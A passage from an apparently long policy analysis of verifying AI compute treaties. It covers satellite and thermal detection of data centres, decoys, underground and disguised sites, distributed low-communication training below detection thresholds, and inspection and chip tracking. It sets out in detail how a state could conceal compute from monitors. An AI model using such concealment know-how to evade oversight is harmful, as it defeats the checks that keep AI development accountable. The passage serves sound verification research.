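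A visible substation would narrow this range. At Memphis, the Federation's analyst correctly inferred the approximate capacity of one substation from the size of another. But substations in China are often indoors, and the Federation gives ordinary reasons for this, such as noise and, in hot countries like the United Arab Emirates, temperature control. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. A treaty that exempted existing construction practices, as the Interim Agreement did, would allow all these designs. The parties could then argue for years about which designs were normal when they signed.

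The best Soviet comparison is the net over the test silo in 1977. American analysts knew the silo was there, but they could not measure how wide the crew was making it, and the agreement limited silo width. A roof over a row of chillers would similarly hide a data centre's capacity but not its existence.

Once the Soviet crew had closed the silo lid, a satellite could no longer measure the shaft. A data centre, however, must get rid of heat for as long as it runs, so a monitor can keep observing it after the building is finished.

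A permanent cover over the air-cooled equipment of a 100-megawatt site would need large openings for ventilation. If the equipment warmed the air by 10 degrees, it would need about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 5 metres a second, the exhaust would need 1,600 square metres of openings, and the incoming air would need a similar area. With too little ventilation, the chillers would draw in their own exhaust and overheat. A thermal camera could detect surfaces heated by the exhaust, and an upward-facing outlet of 1,600 square metres would fill about 130 of HotSat-2's pixels. If the site used cooling towers instead, an ordinary camera might also show white plumes of condensed vapour on cold, damp days.

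Wasil and colleagues were right that the heat of a large site is difficult to mask. But an analyst cannot count the chillers in a covered yard from the heat coming out of it, or reliably convert a HotSat-2 temperature reading into megawatts. Thermal imaging should therefore be better at showing that a known site is running than how large it is. The evidence that it can show even a covered site is running is thin, because SatVu makes the claim in marketing material and the published examples do not include a covered data centre.

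Neither cameras nor power estimates would reveal an upgrade inside an existing building. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. An owner who replaced three-year-old chips with new ones could get about four times the computing (1.6³ = 4.1) from the same power and cooling. The Soviets made a similar but smaller gain by fitting the SS-19 into silos that stayed within the agreed limits.

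Inspectors could check for this, and for covers inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors check a nuclear plant against its declared design. Similar checks at a data centre could help ensure that the builders had not included a hidden room for undeclared chips, which satellites could not check once the roof was on.

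### Decoys: false sites and ordinary ones

A government under a treaty limit would gain little from making its computing look larger than it was, because the apparent excess could count against the limit, as a convincing dummy launcher could under SALT. It might still build fake data centres to draw inspectors away from a real one.

Decoys would not take up much satellite time. The Federation says commercial pictures cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a monitor could photograph a suspicious site every week for a year for a few thousand dollars, or perhaps a few tens of thousands. The owner would have to spend far more to make a decoy look convincing in those pictures.

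In Epoch AI's cost model, the buildings, land and utility works for a data centre cost $12 billion per gigawatt. A full imitation of a 100-megawatt site, with everything except the computing equipment, would therefore cost about $1.2 billion, almost a third of the $3.8 billion for a real one. An empty shell with dummy chillers would be much cheaper, but it would not give off the heat of a real site. Soviet designers could make a dummy lorry give off heat with a few kilowatts. Matching the 100 megawatts of heat from a data centre of this size would take 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $53 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

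The owner of a decoy might use less power than a real data centre would, since a thermal camera could not measure the difference accurately. Electricity records could then expose the decoy, because its demand would be too low for the cooling equipment on display. The decoy would also need staff, parked cars and deliveries to look real. Soviet officers recognised a similar need when they planned to simulate activity at their dummy positions.

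Inspection time is scarcer than satellite time. Inspectors could probably identify a false site within hours, because its halls would contain no working chips, but they would still have used up a visit. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If an AI treaty had the same quota and 90 sites looked equally suspicious, with a real violation at one of them, inspectors choosing 18 sites at random would have a 20 percent chance of finding it in a year. But building the other 89 as full imitations would cost about $107 billion, which is hard to justify when so many real buildings would occupy inspectors just as well.

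In 2023, computing policy researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the estimate, note that Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need between 19 and 74 years to visit every site. The US Energy Information Administration has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts and some as large as 500 megawatts. Their heat and steady electricity demand resemble those of an AI data centre, so it is hard to tell from a thermal picture, such as SatVu's of the Rockdale mine, what the chips are doing.

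Ordinary data centres already act as unintended decoys. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a great many sites still do other work. Some run classified government networks, which gives a government a defensible reason to refuse an inspection. A refusal would then be weak evidence of cheating, much as a Soviet camouflage net was.

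AI data centres look somewhat different from other data centres, because their chips use more power in less space and need more cooling. Scher and Thiergart expected that a government could hide this difference fairly easily. Nobody seems to have tested that, but Epoch AI's miscount at Meta's Prometheus site suggests that the difference is hard to judge even when nobody is hiding it.

Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellites reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation disputed this, and Epoch AI's comparisons with permits and company figures support the Federation on power. Heim and Pilz still have the stronger argument on the type of chip.

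A computing cluster is much harder to move than a Soviet missile launcher, so relocation before an inspection should be a less serious problem. The Soviets could drive a launcher from one garage to another before inspectors arrived, so an empty garage proved little. One published design for a cluster of 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches, and technicians moving it would have to disconnect and rebuild thousands of cable links. If inspectors arrived within a day or two of announcing a visit and found an empty hall with no sign of recent work, they could be fairly sure that it had not held a large cluster that week.

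The number of look-alikes is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret sites. They count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill at most ten sites of 100,000 each, so if monitors had 90 suspicious sites of that size, at least 80 could not be full of missing chips. The monitors would still need inspectors or another source of information to find out which sites those were.

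## Underground, disguised and dispersed AI facilities

Russia's command post under Mount Kosvinsky is a useful precedent for an underground AI data centre, because both would be closed halls full of electrical equipment. The refrigeration plant that the Defence Ministry ordered for Kosvinsky in 2019 could remove about 5 megawatts of heat. A 100-megawatt data centre would have to remove about twenty times as much continuously.

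### Heat under a mountain

Builders of an underground 100-megawatt data centre would first have to excavate space for 20,000 square metres of floor, since a dense data centre uses about 5 kilowatts per square metre. A tunnel 8 metres wide and 7.5 metres high would have to be 2.5 kilometres long to provide that much floor. Digging it would leave a heap of roughly 225,000 cubic metres of broken rock. At the lower density that Khazna planned for Ajman, the tunnel would be 12.5 kilometres long and the heap five times as big.

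The surrounding rock would absorb very little of the heat, because heat moves slowly through stone. After a year, a tunnel wall 20 degrees warmer than the mountain would pass only about 5 watts per square metre into the rock. For the shorter tunnel, that comes to well under 1 megawatt, so nearly all the heat would have to leave in air or water.

Cooling the site with air alone is impractical. Even if the air left the mountain 20 degrees warmer than it entered, the site would need about 4,000 cubic metres a second. In a single tunnel of this size, that air would have to move at about 240 kilometres an hour. At a more practical 36 kilometres an hour (10 metres a second), the exhaust would need 400 square metres of openings, or nearly seven such tunnels, and the incoming air would need the same number.

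Cooling by evaporating water takes less air. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules as it evaporates, so removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 41 kilograms of water a second. That is about 3,500 cubic metres a day, or what 23,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. A monitor could look for the wells, pipeline or pumping station that supplied the water. A cubic metre of air at 30 degrees holds only about 30 grams of water vapour, so the site would still have to blow out at least 1,400 cubic metres of air a second to remove the vapour.

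A river could carry the heat away without any vapour. The site would draw about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second and return it 10 degrees warmer. After mixing, this would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by only about a quarter of a degree, but a stream carrying 5 cubic metres a second by almost 5 degrees. The best place to look is just below the outlet, before the water mixes. In a cold winter, an ordinary camera might show ice-free water there.

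These figures are calculations. The nearest measurement comes from South Korea, where researchers used thermal satellite images to follow warm water from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. But the plant released over a hundred times as much heat as this data centre would, and at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by James Teague and two colleagues, cites the South Korean study and estimates that 150 megawatts would warm the calm water of a lake by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. Along a coast, it estimates, even a modest current would keep the change within natural variation.

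The site also needs electricity, and a power line that ends at a hillside is as suspicious as a road that does. The owner could generate power on the site instead. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each, and they think a government could secretly install a few hundred megawatts this way. But a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a site that generated its own 100 megawatts would have to remove about 300 megawatts of heat.

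Putting a data centre in an old mine would weaken several of these signs, because the mine already has portals, air shafts, a power line and a heap of rock. The site would still give off too much heat for a mine. Large mines commonly move several hundred cubic metres of air a second, while removing the data centre's heat would take several thousand. A mine that used more power and water each year while shipping less ore would also warrant a visit.

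### Sensors in the ground

Compressors, fans and pumps make the ground vibrate, and seismic sensors can detect the vibration through rock that blocks cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these sensors especially helpful for underground sites, but only for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to place them nearby. The owner could also mount the machinery on dampers to reduce the vibration. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how large a site would have to be for the method to work, so the method's value is a matter of judgement.

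Teague and his colleagues calculated that a floating sensor could detect the hum of a large underwater cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. The hum comes from electrical transformers and is at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the mains frequency. Identifying the source would be harder, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. On land, factories and substations would cause the same problem. A hum is better evidence if it comes from a mountain where the government has declared no installation, so the method would work best alongside a treaty that required declarations.

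### Inside a factory, a power plant or another data centre

Teague and his colleagues thought that an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use as cover than a mine, and a mine easier than the seabed. Lorries and staff come and go at a factory anyway, and technicians can reach the chips to repair them. This ranking is a judgement, since they calculated signals only for the underwater case. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the businesses that draw 10 megawatts or more day and night, so a hidden data centre would not stand out by its electricity use.

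A data centre hidden in a factory might stand out when a monitor compares the factory's electricity use with its output. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so one that draws 500 megawatts all year should produce around 313,000 tonnes. If 100 megawatts went to chips, it would produce about 63,000 tonnes less. Smelters differ in efficiency, but usually not by a fifth. The monitor would need electricity records and independent evidence of output, such as shipments. The check would work poorly at a factory where the energy needed per product varies widely.

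Comparing the fuel a power plant burns with the electricity it sells could reveal a data centre hidden on the site. A gas plant that generates 1,000 megawatts at 50% efficiency also gives off 1,000 megawatts of waste heat. A 100-megawatt data centre would add a tenth to that heat, which a thermal camera could not reliably separate from the rest. But the plant would deliver a tenth less electricity to the grid than its fuel use implied, and the data centre would need chillers or cooling towers that a power plant has no obvious use for.

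A cryptocurrency mine looks much more like an AI data centre, but its owner can prove what it does. Mining machines make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and anyone can quickly check the results and estimate from them how many guesses the machines made. If a machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses, a 100-megawatt mine should make 5 million trillion guesses a second. If the results implied only half that number, the machines would have to be old or half the electricity would be going elsewhere. An owner could cheat by presenting results from another mine, so the monitor would have to check that no two mines had claimed the same results.

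From outside, a monitor has less to compare at an ordinary commercial data centre than at a factory or a mine, because the data centre has no comparable output to check. Its customers also expect privacy. An owner could also hide a cluster inside a declared AI data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors treat this as a separate problem from finding a secret building. Measuring a site's power draw may help distinguish training an AI model from running one for users, but they consider it too coarse to show whether the owner is complying. To find a cluster hidden in either kind of data centre, somebody has to inspect the racks.

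### From 100 megawatts to 1

A government could avoid building anything large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) works out how the external signs of a data centre change with its size, assuming one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment outside | What else draws as much, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | Long rows of chillers or towers | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
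| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very many mid-size businesses |

At 1 megawatt, neither the chillers nor the size of the electrical load distinguishes a data centre from an ordinary building. Large chillers of this kind serve about 19 percent of the floor space in American commercial buildings. A 100-kilowatt installation fits in a 12-metre container, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive power signature at that size.

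The number of candidate sites also grows. They estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 megawatt worldwide. At 18 inspections a year, visiting them all would take between 74 and nearly 1,700 years, not counting hospitals and cold stores.

Only the middle of this range is based on a detection test. The largest site that Joshua Clymer's program missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between that size and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that gap. The descriptions of smaller sites come from manufacturers' catalogues and American building surveys, which are good evidence of what is normal but not of what a skilled analyst would miss.

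All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the facility. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they had not studied concealment enough and are very uncertain about what it could achieve.

The threshold is also measured in megawatts, while a treaty would probably limit computing capacity. As chips improve, a 10-megawatt site could hold about four times as many H100-equivalents in three years as it can now, with the same cooling equipment.

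How much this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements, whose ceilings on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak at 16-bit precision, a single 1-megawatt site would pass the lowest ceiling in 29 days, and 100,000 chips would pass the highest in about 290 days. The proposal with the lowest ceiling would also require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which is less than 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find.

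### What splitting a training run costs

Under a high ceiling, a violator using small sites would have to make them work together. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, often a second or a few seconds long, the sites must average their corrections to the model before any of them can continue. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, so a distance of 4,800 kilometres adds only about 24 milliseconds each way. The volume of data causes a greater delay. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

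DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for a number of steps, *H*. Each of the *M* sites then reports how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point, and the average change is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*_old − *θ*_m)

where *θ*_old is the shared starting point and *θ*_m is what site *m* has reached. A second optimisation step uses Δ to produce the next shared version. The sites exchange data once every *H* steps, so the total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, which removes most of the waiting.

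In the best recent test, reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model at eight locations across the United States about as fast as at a single site. The usual method was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same connections, though the researchers called the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites with one-second steps, their method needed 3 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 183 for the usual method.

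The models also performed about as well as those trained by the usual method. At 9 billion parameters, they averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for the usual method, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) had noted that researchers knew little about how such models performed after further training for particular tasks. The Google team reported no harm at that stage, at least for models of the size they tested.

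Larger models need more traffic, roughly in proportion to their parameters. In the simulation with five-second steps, the usual method required 37 gigabits a second and the new one required 0.59. At 500 billion parameters, they would require 3,700 and 59. A government could lease or lay fibre for 59 gigabits a second without much trouble. This extrapolates by a factor of 100, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which low-communication methods worked better as models grew.

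The number of sites may be a tighter limit. The Google team tested up to 16 groups of chips and saw slightly worse results at 16, which they expected larger models and more training data to mitigate. Sixteen sites of 3.2 megawatts each, the largest size that Clymer's program missed, would hold about 51,000 H100s. A violator would need 32 sites of that size to reach 100,000, or 100 sites of 1 megawatt each. Scher and Thiergart considered splitting the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each and thought a government would accept a 30 percent increase in cost. That is a guess about motives, but the Google results make it look reasonable.

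Companies already train models across several sites, for reasons unrelated to hiding. OpenAI has confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood in *multicluster training*. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI judged it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt run over data centres beside 23 gas plants. The data centres would average about 435 megawatts each, so satellites could easily find them. Because training across sites has ordinary uses, a treaty could hardly treat a fast link between two data centres as suspicious in itself.

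Dispersing a training run across several sites exposes its heavy network traffic, which has to travel between buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intercepting communications reveals little about an ordinary training run, because this traffic stays on the internal network. A link running at 59 gigabits a second carries about 640 terabytes a day. Encryption would hide the contents of that traffic but not its volume. A hospital or a cold store has no reason to send so much data, although a large commercial data centre might.

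Scher and Thiergart propose using the same dependence on communication at declared sites. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but cap the group's bandwidth to anything outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but could not contribute efficiently to a secret training run elsewhere. The cap would not help inspectors find secret chips.

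### Suppliers, inspectors and informants

Baker and his co-authors place satellites outside their six main "layers" of verification, on a list of 15 supplementary methods that are too narrow or too easy to get around. Even inspectors would struggle with a well-guarded hidden site or with training spread over many small ones. These conclusions are informed judgements, based on a review of earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They are, however, consistent with what Clymer's program missed.

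Supplier records are one supplement to satellite monitoring, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and the companies that sell them know where they deliver. A government could buy through a front company or make the parts itself, but Baker and his co-authors expect most ways of avoiding satellites to cost more money and require more people to know the secret.

Three of their six layers depend on such people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily silence someone who wanted to talk. They also suggest that whistleblower programmes allow anonymous reports and pay rewards. Intelligence agencies have the strongest record. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies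 instead of discovering them itself.

Developing a leading AI model has so far taken many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. These lists mostly leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 76 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be about 10 percent. The real chances are unknown, and a government that watched its staff closely would lower them. For that reason, Baker and his co-authors say it is unclear how effective these methods are, and they expect them to become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research.

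Monitors could count chips instead of looking for buildings. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so monitors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked, the search for hidden sites would matter only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach them afterwards.

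Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay untraced. These could fill 1,000 sites of 1 megawatt each, and a tenth of the chips would be enough for a training run that takes 100,000. The chips would age and fail, but Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips when a treaty is signed would take about 11,000 two years later. A monitor therefore has most to gain from tracing existing chips before the treaty begins or very soon afterwards.
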